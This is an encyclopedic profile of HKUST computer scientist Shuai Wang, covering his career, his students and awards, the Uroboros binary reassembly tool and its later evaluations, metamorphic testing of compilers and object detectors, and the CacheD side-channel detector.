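# Shuai Wang (HKUST): career and research in binary analysis, software testing and language-model security

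## Education, posts, research group and honors

Shuai Wang (王帥) is a computer scientist and associate professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). He began his research career analyzing compiled programs and now leads a group that works on software security, data privacy and the security of AI systems, including large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

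### Programs without source code

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, such as C. A processor runs only machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for small steps, such as copying a value, adding two values or jumping to another address. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code, and the file it produces is called a binary, or executable.

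Compiling a program discards much of the information in its source code. Suppose a line of C multiplies `price` by `quantity` and stores the result in `total`. The compiler turns that line into a few instructions that load two values from memory, multiply them and write the product back. The processor doesn't need the three names. A compiler can leave names in the file, along with notes on which numbers are addresses, but vendors usually strip out most of this before shipping a product. Most binaries also don't mark where one function (a self-contained unit of the program) ends and the next begins.

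Reverse engineering means working back from a binary to something a person or a tool can understand and change. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Advanced Reverse Engineering Techniques for Binary Code Security Retrofitting and Analysis* (2018), describes it as analyzing and retrofitting executables when the source code is unavailable. This is the normal situation in security work, because companies sell software as binaries, the source code for old programs gets lost, and malware writers do not publish theirs.

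Several defenses depend on binary analysis. Software fault isolation rewrites an untrusted program, instruction by instruction, so that it cannot break a given policy. Control-flow integrity restricts a program to a fixed map of permitted jumps, which an analyst must first recover from the binary if there is no source code. Return-oriented programming is an attack that strings together fragments of code already in the victim program; to defend against it, an analyst must find and remove the usable fragments. Binary analysis is also useful when the source code is available, because compilers have bugs and can introduce faults that do not appear in the source.

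### Career

Wang earned a B.S. at Peking University and then a Ph.D. in Information Sciences and Technology from the college of that name at Pennsylvania State University. His HKUST faculty profile lists the doctoral field as "Informatics". Dinghao Wu advised him and chaired his committee, which also included Peng Liu, Sencun Zhu, Trent Jaeger and Danfeng Zhang. Andrea Tapia, the director of graduate programs, also reviewed the dissertation, which is dated August 2018. It centers on Uroboros, a tool that disassembles a binary into code that can be reassembled into a working program. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research partly funded the research.

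Besides being an examiner, Zhang published papers with Wang, Wu and others in 2017 and 2019 on secrets that leak through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Wang continued this research in Hong Kong, and it accounts for a large part of his later work.

He was a postdoctoral scholar in the AST lab at ETH Zurich in 2018–2019, according to his HKUST homepage. He joined HKUST as an assistant professor in 2019 and became an associate professor with tenure, which the university calls "substantiation", in 2024. He is also his department's postgraduate coordinator. He has regularly taught Principles of Cybersecurity since autumn 2019, and in spring 2026 he taught a course on artificial intelligence in cybersecurity.

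Wang now lists AI security, software security and data privacy as his research areas. His faculty profile has an older description, which lists binary code analysis and low-level security as his specialties and does not mention AI. On his homepage, he says the group's recent aim is to reduce security risks at every level of AI systems, from a model's algorithms to the systems that run it.

HKUST's research portal lists several of Wang's projects. He led one on side channels in AI infrastructure from May 2023 to September 2024. (A side channel is an unintended trace of a computation, such as its pattern of memory access, that reveals secret data.) Another, from January 2024 to December 2026, is about testing and repairing deep learning systems that use secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. He and Yinqian Zhang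 of the Southern University of Science and Technology lead a third, which runs to the end of 2027, on software side channels in trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor built to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. He is a co-investigator on a fourth, on private machine learning in GPU clouds. Most of his funding comes from Hong Kong's public research schemes. In January 2026 he was among the investigators on 13 HKUST projects that won funding from two of the larger schemes, the Collaborative Research Fund and the Research Impact Fund.

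### The research group

Eight students finished doctorates under Wang between 2023 and 2025. The work of four of them and of Daoyuan Wu, a research assistant professor, is fairly representative of the group's research.

| Collaborator | Role at HKUST | Doctoral thesis there | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daoyuan Wu | Research assistant professor, 2024–2025 | None (came as faculty) | Assistant professor, Lingnan University |
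| Yuanyuan Yuan | Ph.D. student, 2020–2024 | Side channel analysis for AI infrastructures | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University |
| Pingchuan Ma | Ph.D. student, 2020–2024; postdoc, 2024–2025 | Algorithms, applications and verification of causal structure learning | Professor, Zhejiang University of Technology |
| Zongjie Li | Ph.D. student, 2021–2025 | Enhancing and hardening neural code models | Not listed |
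| Zhenlan Ji | Ph.D. student, 2021–2025 | Causality-driven interpretation and inspection of deep learning systems | Assistant professor, Nara Institute of Science and Technology, Japan |

Wu was writing papers with Wang before he arrived. The two co-wrote a 2023 study of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, with Yuzhou Fang as first author. In February 2025 Wu won a Distinguished Paper Award at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) for PropertyGPT, which uses LLMs to help prove that smart contracts behave as intended. It was the first such award for a Hong Kong university, according to HKUST's *Prof. WU Daoyuan Received Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS Symposium 2025* (2025). Wang does not list PropertyGPT among his publications, so the award is not one of his honors.

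Yuan works on side channels and was a postdoc at ETH Zurich before moving to Tsinghua. Her thesis won the department's 2024 award for the best doctoral dissertation, and Ma's won it a year later. Ma studies causal structure learning, the problem of working out from data which variables influence which others. He was a visiting scholar at UC Berkeley's Sky Lab. In *Pingchuan Ma*, he names himself as co-founder, with Wang, of CipherInsight, which sells tools for computing on private data.

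Li studied neural code models, which write or analyze programs. He is first author of a 2023 paper on watermarks that help the owner of a code-generating model prove that someone has copied it. Ji applied causal analysis to deep learning systems to explain why they behave as they do. Wu, Ma, Li and Ji co-authored SelfDefend, a 2025 defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make an LLM answer requests it was trained to refuse. Its first author is Xunguang Wang, who is also associated with these projects.

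Wang has collaborated with Zhendong Su, a professor at ETH Zurich, for longer than any student has stayed in the group. They wrote about payment bugs in Ethereum smart contracts in 2019 and have published together regularly since. Su co-authored four of the 2025 papers on Wang's publication list, on subjects including graphics compilers and the theft of training data from LLMs.

### Where the group publishes

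Computer science research is published mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, and each field has a few leading ones. In security, Wang's group publishes at USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and NDSS. *Reassembleable Disassembling*, his first paper at these conferences, appeared at USENIX Security in 2015 with Wang as first author. Students and colleagues led most of the later papers, including Zhibo Liu's on decompiling neural networks (USENIX Security 2023) and Xunguang Wang's evaluation of jailbreak guardrails (IEEE S&P 2026).

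The group publishes its software engineering work at ICSE, ASE, FSE and ISSTA. Liu and Wang had a paper on testing C decompilers at ISSTA in 2020, and the group had six papers there in 2026. In programming languages, the 2019 paper with Su on payment bugs appeared at OOPSLA, and Dongwei Xiao's work on graphics compilers appeared at PLDI in 2025. Machine learning papers came later and are still the smaller share. Yuan had a paper at ICLR in 2021 on reconstructing private images from side channels, Ao Sun had one at NeurIPS in 2023 on explaining image classifiers, and Ruixuan Huang had one at ICLR in 2026 on measuring jailbreaks. The papers at the database conferences SIGMOD and VLDB reflect Ma's interests.

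Wang reviews for many of the same conferences. In 2023 he sat on eight program committees, the panels that decide which papers a conference accepts. In 2025 he served on the committees for IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ASE and CCS, and CCS gave him a Top Reviewer Award. His homepage lists CCS and OOPSLA for 2026, and Researchr's *Shuai Wang* page, which records conference roles, adds ASE. For 2027 his homepage lists IEEE S&P and ICSE. He has done less reviewing since 2023, and his homepage says departmental duties limit what he can take on from autumn 2025.

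### Honors

*PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang's paper on finding bugs in physics simulators, won the first of the major paper prizes, an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award, at ASE in September 2023. The conference gave ten of these awards among 134 accepted papers and 629 submissions, according to another winner's page at NTU in Singapore. This agrees with HKUST's *Dr. Shuai Wang Received the ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award*, which says about 7% of accepted papers received the award. REEF, a framework for collecting real vulnerabilities and their fixes, won a separate distinguished paper award in the conference's industry challenge track. Its first author is Chaozheng Wang.

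*CipherSteal*, a paper on stealing the input data of neural networks that run inside trusted execution environments, won a Distinguished Paper Award at IEEE S&P in May 2025. Its seven authors, in order, are Yuan, Liu, Sen Deng, Yanzuo Chen, Wang, Yinqian Zhang and Su, according to HKUST's *Prof. WANG Shuai and Team Recognized with Distinguished Paper Award*.

The MIT Programming Languages Review chose Xiao's PLDI paper on graphics compilers for its 2026 workshop. The Review is a student-run committee that dates from 2023, according to SIGPLAN's *MIT Programming Languages Review Workshop 2026* (2026). It selects eight or nine papers in a typical year, according to Wang's homepage, but the 2026 list has ten. The committee considered no papers by MIT authors, and it says that its selection is "not meant to provide an objective evaluation" and favors work that appealed to its members. Selection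 shows that well-informed readers liked the paper, but it is a lesser honor than the two conference prizes.

Wang lists two Hong Kong awards from 2025 for data privacy. One, which he calls the Hong Kong ICT FinTech Award, was a Bronze Award given jointly to CipherInsight and HKUST in a category for virtual assets, payment, blockchain and AI applications. The winning system uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation is correct without revealing the data behind it. A developer writes ordinary Python, and a compiler converts it into a form from which the system can generate a proof. A bank could then let a regulator check a credit risk analysis without handing over its customers' records.

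The company's entry in Hong Kong ICT Awards' *FinTech Award* (2025) lists deployment at "leading institutions" and data collaboration between Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The judges praised the patented methods for generating proofs across several machines but considered the technology to be at a relatively early stage of adoption, which suggests that those deployments are still few. The second award is Cybersecurity Project of the Year at Tech Fest Hong Kong, which Wang lists without naming the project.

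He has also received research awards from Google and from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, two from the CCF-Tencent Rhino-Bird program, and an Early Career Award from Hong Kong's University Grants Committee. He gives no years for these awards. According to HKUST's portal, he is also on Stanford University's 2024 list of the top 2% of scientists, which is based on citations.

### Public talks

Members of the group presented their work on compiled neural networks at Black Hat, a conference for security practitioners, in the United States in 2023 and in Europe in 2024. Wang also lists recent keynotes and invited seminars at the Hong Kong CyberSecurity Summit and in two Hong Kong Police Force series, "Cyber Friday" and the "Cyber Command Course". He does not give the titles or subjects of these talks.

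## Taking compiled programs apart and rebuilding them

Assembly is the readable form of machine code, with one line for each processor instruction. A disassembler translates machine code into assembly, and an assembler does the reverse. In principle, anyone could change a program without its source code by disassembling it, editing the assembly and assembling it again, but in 2015 this did not work, even for small programs. Wang, Wang and Wu surveyed commercial and academic tools in *Reassembleable Disassembling* and found none whose output an assembler could turn back into a working program without manual repair.

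Wang and his co-authors considered IDA Pro the best commercial disassembler, but its manual states that the assembly it produces is for analysis only. They tested another tool, Dagger, on a C program that did nothing, and it reported several errors and produced code that would not compile. A third tool, MC-Semantics, produced code that compiled, but the rebuilt programs gave different results from the originals.

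### Why moving code breaks a program

The main obstacle is that a stripped binary refers to variables and functions only by numeric address. In handwritten assembly, each variable or function has a name, called a label. The linker, which joins the parts of a program into one file, later chooses the addresses and replaces the labels with them. Suppose an instruction reads a variable at address 0xc0 (0x marks a hexadecimal number). If someone inserts code and the variable moves to 0xd0, the instruction still reads 0xc0 and gets the wrong data.

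Older tools avoided the problem by leaving the original code where it was. To count how often a block of instructions runs, for example, a patching tool overwrites the start of the block with a jump to a new section at the end of the file. The new section contains the counter, the instructions that the jump displaced, and a jump back. The program makes two extra jumps every time it reaches the block. A long jump on an x86 processor takes up five bytes, so it usually displaces more than one instruction, and the displaced instructions must still work at their new address.

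Other tools duplicate the code section and edit the copy. They leave jumps in the original so that references to old addresses lead to the copy. This saves time when there are many changes, but it can nearly double the size of the file. Both methods also make the program harder to process again. Wang found that objdump, a standard disassembler, made many errors on the output of DynInst, a widely used tool that employs both.

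### How Uroboros works

Uroboros, named after the serpent that eats its own tail, recovers the labels instead. Wang and his coauthors call this approach reassembleable disassembling. Its central step, which they call symbolization, is to decide which numbers in a binary are addresses and replace them with labels.

Uroboros first disassembles the code with objdump. Compilers sometimes place data between instructions, and decoding that data as code produces nonsense. A validator looks for invalid instructions and for direct jumps that leave the program or land in the middle of an instruction. It marks the bytes responsible as a gap, and objdump decodes the file again without them. The cycle repeats until no errors remain or time runs out. This method, which comes from an earlier tool called BinCFI, reported no errors on the 244 binaries in the study, so the team did not treat decoding as the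 hard part.

Next, Uroboros sorts possible references by where they are and where they point. A function call refers from code to code, and an instruction that reads a variable refers from code to data. Data can also refer to code, as in a table of function addresses, or to other data. Uroboros treats a number inside an instruction as a reference if it falls within the program's address space and, when it points to code, points to the first byte of an instruction. This simple filter identified every such reference correctly in the 244 binaries.

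Numbers in the data sections are harder, because those sections are continuous runs of bytes with nothing to show where one value ends and the next begins. The team made three assumptions:

- **Alignment.** Addresses in data are stored at multiples of four bytes in 32-bit programs and eight bytes in 64-bit programs. Compilers usually arrange data this way because processors read it faster.
- **Fixed data.** Users will change only the code. The data sections can then keep their old addresses, and references from data to data need no labels.
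- **Function pointers.** An address in the data that points to code is either the start of a function or an entry in a jump table, a list of destinations that compilers create for branches with many cases.

*Ramblr* (Wang, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017), a later critique, gives an example that shows how these tests work. (The first author is Ruoyu Wang, then at the University of California, Santa Barbara.) The bytes 3d ec 04 08 are stored at address 0x8060080 in a 32-bit program whose code occupies addresses 0x8000000 to 0x8050000. An x86 processor stores the lowest byte first, so the bytes form the number 0x0804ec3d. This could be the integer 134,540,349 or an address in the code, but in the example the bytes represent the floating-point number 4 × 10⁻³⁴.

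The value falls within the program's address space, so it passes the first test, and it is aligned because it is stored at a multiple of four. An instruction must also start at 0x0804ec3d. Instructions on x86 vary in length, so many addresses fall in the middle of one. If an instruction starts there, the value must still be the start of a function or part of a jump table. Few instructions meet that condition, so the last test removes most coincidences, but an ordinary number can still happen to equal a function's address.

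A single false positive or false negative can break a program. A false positive occurs if the value is an integer but Uroboros gives it a label. If a user then adds 16 bytes of instructions near the start of the program, the linker gives the label its new address, and the integer changes from 134,540,349 to 134,540,365. A false negative occurs if the value is the address of a function but Uroboros leaves it as a number. After the same edit, the function moves by 16 bytes but the number stays the same, so the program jumps to the wrong place and will probably crash.

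A binary also contains tables that help the operating system load and run it. Uroboros replaces addresses that lead to library functions with the functions' names, so the linker can build a new table. It restores the names that other files need and finds the main function from the instructions that pass its address to the C library. An ordinary assembler can then build the program.

The output is a normal binary, so Uroboros can process it again. In early trials, each round added another copy of the C library's start-up and shut-down code, and a program grew to five or six times its original size after 1,000 rounds. Uroboros now removes these copies, along with unused padding, and growth over repeated rounds is close to zero.

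### How well it worked

The team compiled 122 C programs for 32-bit and 64-bit processors, producing 244 binaries. The set included 103 programs from GNU Coreutils (basic Linux commands such as `ls`), 12 from the SPEC2006 benchmark and seven others, among them gzip and several web servers. They stripped the binaries, rebuilt them with Uroboros and ran functional tests. They also compared the recovered labels with the linker's records.

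All the Coreutils and the seven other programs passed under every combination of assumptions the team tried. The failures were all in SPEC2006, and gobmk, which plays the board game Go, had by far the most false positives.

| Assumptions used | 32-bit binaries that failed | 64-bit binaries that failed | False positives in 32-bit gobmk | False positives in 64-bit gobmk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 8 | 1,348 | 2,437 |
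| Alignment | 3 | 3 | 985 | 1,079 |
| Alignment and fixed data | 3 | 3 | 912 | 7 |
| Alignment and function pointers | 1 | 2 | 78 | 1,073 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In the 32-bit version of gobmk, most of the misleading numbers looked like code addresses, so the function-pointer assumption helped most. In the 64-bit version, they looked like data addresses, and fixing the data sections in place removed nearly all of them. With all three assumptions, gobmk was the only program with errors, and no program had false negatives. The 64-bit version still had one false positive, but it passed its tests because they did not exercise the affected part.

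These results probably overstate how well the method works. The team worked out its rules by studying the same 244 binaries it used for testing. It also took function starting addresses from the compiler, although a stripped binary does not normally provide them.

On 32-bit binaries, rebuilding slowed Coreutils by an average of 0.44%, SPEC2006 by 0.29% and the other programs by 0.52%. Average file size grew by less than 1% in each group.

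Wang's dissertation also compares Uroboros with older tools for adding code to programs. In one test, the tools inserted a counter into every basic block, a run of instructions with one entrance and one exit. DynInst increased file size by 131.2% on average, and Uroboros by less than 40%. But Uroboros slowed the programs by 93.38%, compared with 76.56% for DynInst, which avoids some unnecessary saving and restoring of the processor's status flags. When the tools counted only function calls, both slowed programs by about 2.9%, while file size grew by 119.1% with DynInst and 2.0% with Uroboros. All the programs Uroboros produced passed their tests, but two that DynInst produced failed.

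Uroboros had a larger speed advantage over Pin, which inserts code while a program runs. Recording which blocks a program executes had an average overhead of 2.77 times with Uroboros and 9.76 times with Pin. Pin's overhead was 2.47 times even when it inserted nothing.

Shuai Wang and colleagues designed Uroboros for C programs that had not been deliberately obscured and did not modify their own code. They said it did not fully support C++, whose binaries have extra tables for constructors and exception handling. Their main tests used only the GCC compiler. In a smaller test with Clang, all seven 32-bit programs passed.

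### Later tests of the heuristics

Ruoyu Wang and colleagues got much worse results from Uroboros. On 32-bit Coreutils, it broke 22.64% of the programs compiled without optimization and 56.61% of those compiled at the lowest standard optimization level. At higher levels, it failed too often for a useful comparison. Their own tool, Ramblr, broke none of these programs at the two levels they compared.

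The Ramblr team had turned off the fixed-data assumption because it prevents users from enlarging some data sections. This does not fully explain the difference, since all the Coreutils had passed the 2015 tests without that assumption. The compiler and Coreutils versions had also changed, and the team had to fix several bugs in the prototype before testing it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure rate came from the method and how much from the prototype.

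However, they found weaknesses in the method. One is that ordinary data can happen to look like an address. The Coreutils program `factor` stores a list of gaps between prime numbers, and four neighboring gaps are 6, 4, 6 and 8. Read together, those bytes form 0x08060406, which is a valid address in one optimized version of the program. If a tool replaces that number with a label and the supposed target then moves by 16 bytes, the first gap changes from 6 to 22.

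Optimization causes another problem. In one of their examples, the program indexes an array at 0x804a034 by a letter, starting from A. The compiler saves a subtraction by storing the array's address minus 4 times the character code of A, which is 0x8049f30. That number lies outside every section of the program, so Uroboros treats it as an ordinary integer. Ramblr also checks numbers up to 4 KB outside each section and traces how the program uses them. To mistake fewer values for addresses, it identifies text, floating-point numbers and arrays. It does not rebuild a program if it detects unusual operations on addresses, such as encryption.

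In *Datalog Disassembly*, Flores-Montoya and Schulte (2019) replaced fixed rules with a points system. Their tool, Ddisasm, considers several interpretations of the same bytes, such as an address or a piece of text, and gives each one points. An address gains points if it is aligned (a requirement in Uroboros), refers to the start of an instruction or sits among other likely addresses. It loses points if the program reads data from the middle of it. When interpretations overlap, Ddisasm discards the one with fewer points.

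The researchers tested Ddisasm on 7,658 binaries from seven compiler versions. Ddisasm made symbolization errors in 21 binaries and Ramblr in 1,551. For 25 real-world applications, 99.90% of the binaries rebuilt with Ddisasm passed their tests, compared with 39.90% for Ramblr. For Ddisasm, this test was harder than the one in 2015 because the researchers inserted empty instructions throughout the code and extra bytes before each data section, which moved everything. They set the points before trying the newest versions of GCC and Clang, and accuracy stayed about the same with them.

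Ramblr did much worse here than in its own paper, partly because newer compilers can arrange code in ways that break a heuristic that used to work almost perfectly. On Coreutils binaries built with GCC and Clang, 315 of its 323 failures came from a single kind of error in programs compiled with Clang 9.0.1.

In *Reassembly is Hard* (2023), Kim, Kim and colleagues presented Reassessor, which compares the assembly that a compiler produced with the assembly that a tool recovered from the binary. They used it to test Ramblr, Ddisasm and RetroWrite on 14,688 binaries. All three tools made symbolization errors. Ddisasm processed 14,575 of the binaries, but only 221 of the results had no errors.

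The other 14,354 programs would not necessarily fail, because Reassessor counts an error even when the recovered reference leads to the right address but uses the wrong label. Suppose the original code refers to a point 36 bytes after the start of a variable, and the tool gives that point its own label. The program works until someone changes the distance between the variable's start and that point. Such compound references made up 6.28% of all references in the collection, and the tools recovered only 34.6% of them correctly.

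Kim and colleagues checked two of Uroboros's assumptions but did not run the tool. The function-pointer assumption failed in 0.65% of the binaries, mainly because of `goto` statements, which let a program jump to an arbitrary point in a function. They also estimated that keeping the data sections at their original addresses would eliminate at least 43.25% of the errors they had found in the other tools. They consider this restriction, which Ramblr rejected, practical for users who only need to change code.

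Many newer programs are position-independent, meaning they can run at any address, and include a relocation table listing the absolute addresses that need adjusting. RetroWrite's developers argued that this table made reliable rebuilding possible without a complete map of the program's possible paths. Kim and colleagues found an exception in jump tables, which can store the distance between two labels instead of an address. The relocation table does not always list these distances, so a tool must still work out where each jump table ends.

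### Finding functions and varying programs

The dissertation includes two applications related to Uroboros. One of them, FID, finds where functions start in a stripped binary, which was one of the gaps in the 2015 work. Earlier machine-learning tools did this by learning typical sequences of bytes or instructions. Wang showed how fragile this can be by adding one do-nothing instruction near the start of a function in `basename`, a Coreutils program. ByteWeight, an existing tool, recognized the function before the change but not after.

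FID learns from what the code does. Uroboros first divides the program into basic blocks. FID then runs each block with symbols in place of actual values (symbolic execution) and records a formula for the final content of each register, a small storage slot in the processor. In the `basename` example, one formula shows that the block lowers the stack pointer by 32 bytes, which makes room for the function's local data. The added instruction changes none of the formulas. FID converts the formulas into numbers, and several classifiers vote on whether the block starts a function.

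Wang tested FID on programs built with three compilers at four optimization levels, and it was at least as accurate as existing tools. On highly optimized code that a tool had deliberately obscured, a version of FID that also collected the destinations of function calls had the best combined score for precision and recall.

The other application is making many different versions of the same program, so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. The many ways to do this include reordering blocks and substituting equivalent instructions, and each makes the program somewhat slower or larger. Wang looked for combinations that would work better together. He measured how much each one changed the binary and how many code fragments useful to attackers it removed, then weighed these benefits against the slowdown and increase in size. The selected combination performed better than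 any single method in the set.

### From disassembly to decompilation

At HKUST, Wang's group extended this research to decompilation, which translates machine code into a higher-level form such as C. The group has tested C decompilers and has also decompiled neural networks compiled into standalone binaries, aiming to recover the networks' structure.

DecLLM, which Wong and colleagues presented at ISSTA in 2025, uses an LLM to repair decompiled code so that it compiles again. Uroboros was designed ten years earlier with the same goal for assembly code.

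## Finding bugs and information leaks in complex software

A faulty compiler or decompiler often produces, without warning, a program that runs but returns wrong answers, and a tester who doesn't know the right answers can't tell. Much of the Wang group's testing work uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs are consistent with one another. The group also uses side-channel analysis to look for programs that return the right answers but leak secrets through the way they use memory.

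### Testing without a known answer

Software engineers call any source of right answers an oracle. An accountant can serve as the oracle for a payroll program. An object detector, which finds and labels the things in a photograph, lacks a convenient oracle because someone would have to label every test image by hand.

Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and Siu-Ming Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report at HKUST, two decades before Wang joined the university. (He has since written papers with both Chen and Cheung.) Let f be the program, x an input, T a change to the input and R a relation between two outputs. T and R form a metamorphic relation if, for a correct program and every valid x,

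R( f(x), f(T(x)) ) is true.

Someone testing a program that computes sines probably doesn't know the sine of 0.7, but the sine of any x equals the sine of π − x. The tester can therefore run the program on 0.7 and on π − 0.7 and report a bug if the results differ by more than rounding error.

Wang and Su applied this to photographs in *Metamorphic Object Insertion for Testing Object Detection Systems* (2020). Their tool, MetaOD, extracts objects from images, selects a suitable one and inserts it into another photograph so that the result looks natural. Write D(x) for the objects that the detector finds in photograph x, and x + o for the same photograph with object o added. The relation is

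D(x + o), leaving out o, equals D(x).

Suppose a detector finds a bus and two pedestrians in a street scene. If the tool adds a car to an empty part of the road, the detector should still find the bus and both pedestrians. If it now finds only one pedestrian, it has made a mistake on one of the two images. The tool can catch this mistake without anyone labeling either image.

Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained models and found tens of thousands of images that caused errors, though one weakness in a detector can cause errors on many images. They also retrained a model on images that had caused errors. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, rose from 9.3 to 10.5, a real gain, but the model was still weak.

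*Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues that when an object pasted into a photograph looks out of place to a person, a detector's failure on that image may reveal little about its ability. The paper proposes reconstructing vehicles in three dimensions and using the photograph's perspective to place them. The objection matters more for self-driving cars, which will never encounter badly pasted objects on the road, than for compilers, which should translate every valid program correctly, however odd it looks.

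### The same idea in compilers

For a compiler C, the tester changes a program P into T(P), which looks different but does the same thing. For every input i, the two compiled programs should give the same result:

run( C(P), i ) = run( C(T(P)), i ).

**Deep learning compilers** turn a neural network into an efficient executable. They pass the network through several intermediate forms and optimize it along the way, so errors can enter at many points. Xiao, Liu and colleagues built a tool called MT-DLComp for *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning Compilers* (2022). It changes a network in ways that should not affect its predictions, then compiles both versions and compares their predictions. Multiplying a layer's output by one would be a simple example. The researchers tested four popular compilers and traced the failures to four bugs, according to *Proj CDeepFuzz Paper Reading*, a reader's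 notes on the paper.

**Secure multi-party computation (MPC) compilers** translate ordinary-looking programs into protocols for computing on several parties' private data. A silent error is especially hard to notice here, because no party sees all the inputs. Li, Xiao and colleagues presented a tester called MT-MPC in *Metamorphic Testing of Secure Multi-Party Computation (MPC) Compilers* (2024). Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Testing of MPC Compilers*, describe three kinds of change that it makes:

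- It adds code that never runs or wraps statements in redundant conditions, as Chengnian Sun, Vu Le and Zhendong Su had done for C compilers in 2016.
- It makes private variables public, or public ones private. The compiled protocol changes, but the result should not.
- It switches data types or compiler settings, so that the compiler builds a different low-level circuit for the same calculation.

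MT-MPC found 13 bugs in three compilers, MP-SPDZ, EMP Toolkit and EzPC, and developers fixed nine of them.

A bug that Watzinger and colleagues later found in MP-SPDZ shows how such a harmless change can expose an error. Their program stored 1 in an array, overwrote it with 0 and then did an unrelated multiplication. The array should have held 0, but the compiled program returned 1. When they wrote the 0 as 0 × 1, the program returned 0, and the different results revealed the bug. MP-SPDZ groups independent operations together to reduce communication between the parties, but it had not recorded that the second write had to come after the first.

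**Graphics shader compilers** translate shaders, the small programs that compute what appears on a screen, into instructions for a graphics processor. In *Metamorphic Shader Fusion for Testing Graphics Shader Compilers* (2023), Xiao, Liu and Wang combined two shaders into one. The combined shader's image should match the image made by running the two shaders separately and combining their results.

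Xiao, Wang and colleagues then focused on the last stage of compilation, the back end, in *Divergence-aware Testing of Graphics Shader Compiler Back-ends* (2025). A graphics processor runs the same instructions for many pixels at once. If a condition is true for some pixels and false for others, the group diverges, and the processor has to run both branches and keep each result only for the pixels it belongs to. The back end has to handle this correctly. A test shader in which every pixel takes the same branch hardly tests this, so the researchers designed their tests around divergence.

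The group has kept extending the method. Its MTZK tool (2025) found 21 bugs in four industrial compilers for zero-knowledge proofs, and developers promptly patched 15 of them. Wang's publication list at HKUST also includes papers on metamorphic testing of graph databases, audio moderation software and the spatial reasoning of embodied agents.

### What a broken relation proves

If the relation is valid and the two outputs violate it, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation does not show which. In the MP-SPDZ example, the original program gave the wrong result and the altered one was right, but the tester learned this only by working out what the program should do. Finding the faulty line in the compiler takes further work, and several failing tests may have the same cause.

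False alarms occur when the relation does not hold exactly. A program that divides by zero has no defined result, so a correct compiler may treat two versions of it differently. Rounding can also cause false alarms, because an optimizer may change the order of additions and get a slightly different answer without making a mistake. Testers therefore allow small differences, but they will miss real errors if they allow too much. MT-MPC avoided fixed-point numbers because some MPC compilers round them unpredictably.

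The method also misses any bug that affects both outputs in the same way. For example, a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in both photographs satisfies the relation. In MP-SPDZ, shifting a secret −1 by zero places should leave it unchanged, but the result was 2⁶³ − 1. If the tester makes a harmless change elsewhere in the program, both versions can return the same wrong number.

Comparing outputs also doesn't reveal when a protocol computes the right answer but leaks someone's data. *Is MPC Secure* presents a separate tool, MPCGuard, that uses neural networks to look for such leaks. The evaluation covered 29 implementations in three frameworks, including MP-SPDZ.

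There is also a good case that MPC compilers already had an oracle, since most MPC programs do ordinary arithmetic that Python can do without the cryptography. Watzinger and colleagues built BabelFuzz, which writes each test program in both Python and the compiler's own language and compares the results. They could not run MT-MPC because its program generator was not public and their request for it went unanswered. Instead, they tested BabelFuzz on the nine fixed bugs, once with the Python comparison and once with their own metamorphic relations.

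Both versions found all nine bugs in every run. The median time per bug ranged from about one minute to four hours with Python, and from 13 minutes to 21 hours with metamorphic relations. Python runs much faster than a second MPC program, but that would explain only a roughly threefold difference. The gap was much larger for most bugs, so the Python comparison also seems to be the more sensitive test. BabelFuzz later found 27 new bugs in four compilers, only two of them first through metamorphic testing.

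These results suggest that a tester should look for a simple reference program before settling for a relation. The method is still useful where no such program exists. Pointer arithmetic, for example, has no faithful equivalent in Python, and object detectors have no simple reference program at all.

### How memory access gives away a key

All of these tests check a program's output. A program with correct output can still leak information through a side channel, and the processor's cache is a common source of such leaks.

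The cache stores data in blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. Data that is not in the cache has to come from main memory, which can take hundreds of processor cycles longer. An attacker whose program runs on the same machine, as can happen in a shared cloud, can use these timing differences to infer which lines another program has used. If which lines the program uses depends on a secret, the attacker learns something about the secret.

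RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power. A simple method goes through the bits of the exponent one at a time, squaring the running result at every bit and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The extra multiplication reads memory, so someone who can see when it happens can recover the key.

Removing the branch does not necessarily solve the problem. Another method uses several bits of the exponent at once to pick a precomputed number from a table. No branch depends on the table position, but the position depends on the key, so the program accesses different cache lines for different keys.

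### CacheD: one run, examined exactly

Existing tools could detect this second kind of leak, but they gave only an upper limit on how much a program might reveal. A limit above zero didn't tell a developer which line to fix, or whether anything needed fixing. In the 2017 Penn State paper *CacheD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues set out to identify the exact instruction causing a leak.

CacheD needs a recording of one run of the compiled program and the location of the secret, which an analyst finds largely by hand. It first discards every instruction that does not depend on the secret. It then goes through the rest using symbolic execution, as FID does, and writes the address of each memory access as a formula F(k), where k is the secret. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, looks for two secrets k and k′ such that

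(F(k) >> 6 ≠ F(k′) >> 6) and C.

The operation >> 6 drops the last six bits of an address, which give the position within a 64-byte cache line and do not affect which line is accessed. C is the set of conditions under which the program follows the recorded path. If the solver finds a pair of secrets, the instruction can access different cache lines for different keys, and the developer gets the pair as an example.

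The paper illustrates this with a table of 128 four-byte numbers and a secret that selects an entry. If the table starts at the beginning of a cache line, a secret of 1 selects the entry at byte 4, in the first line, and a secret of 30 selects the entry at byte 120, in the second, so this access leaks. Another instruction in the same program uses only the remainder of the index after division by 4. It always reads from the first 16 bytes, which are all in the same line, and the solver correctly finds no leak.

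The team used CacheD to analyze nine implementations of RSA, ElGamal and AES encryption, with more than 120 million recorded instructions, in under 17 hours of processor time. The tool reported 156 vulnerable points, 72 of them new.

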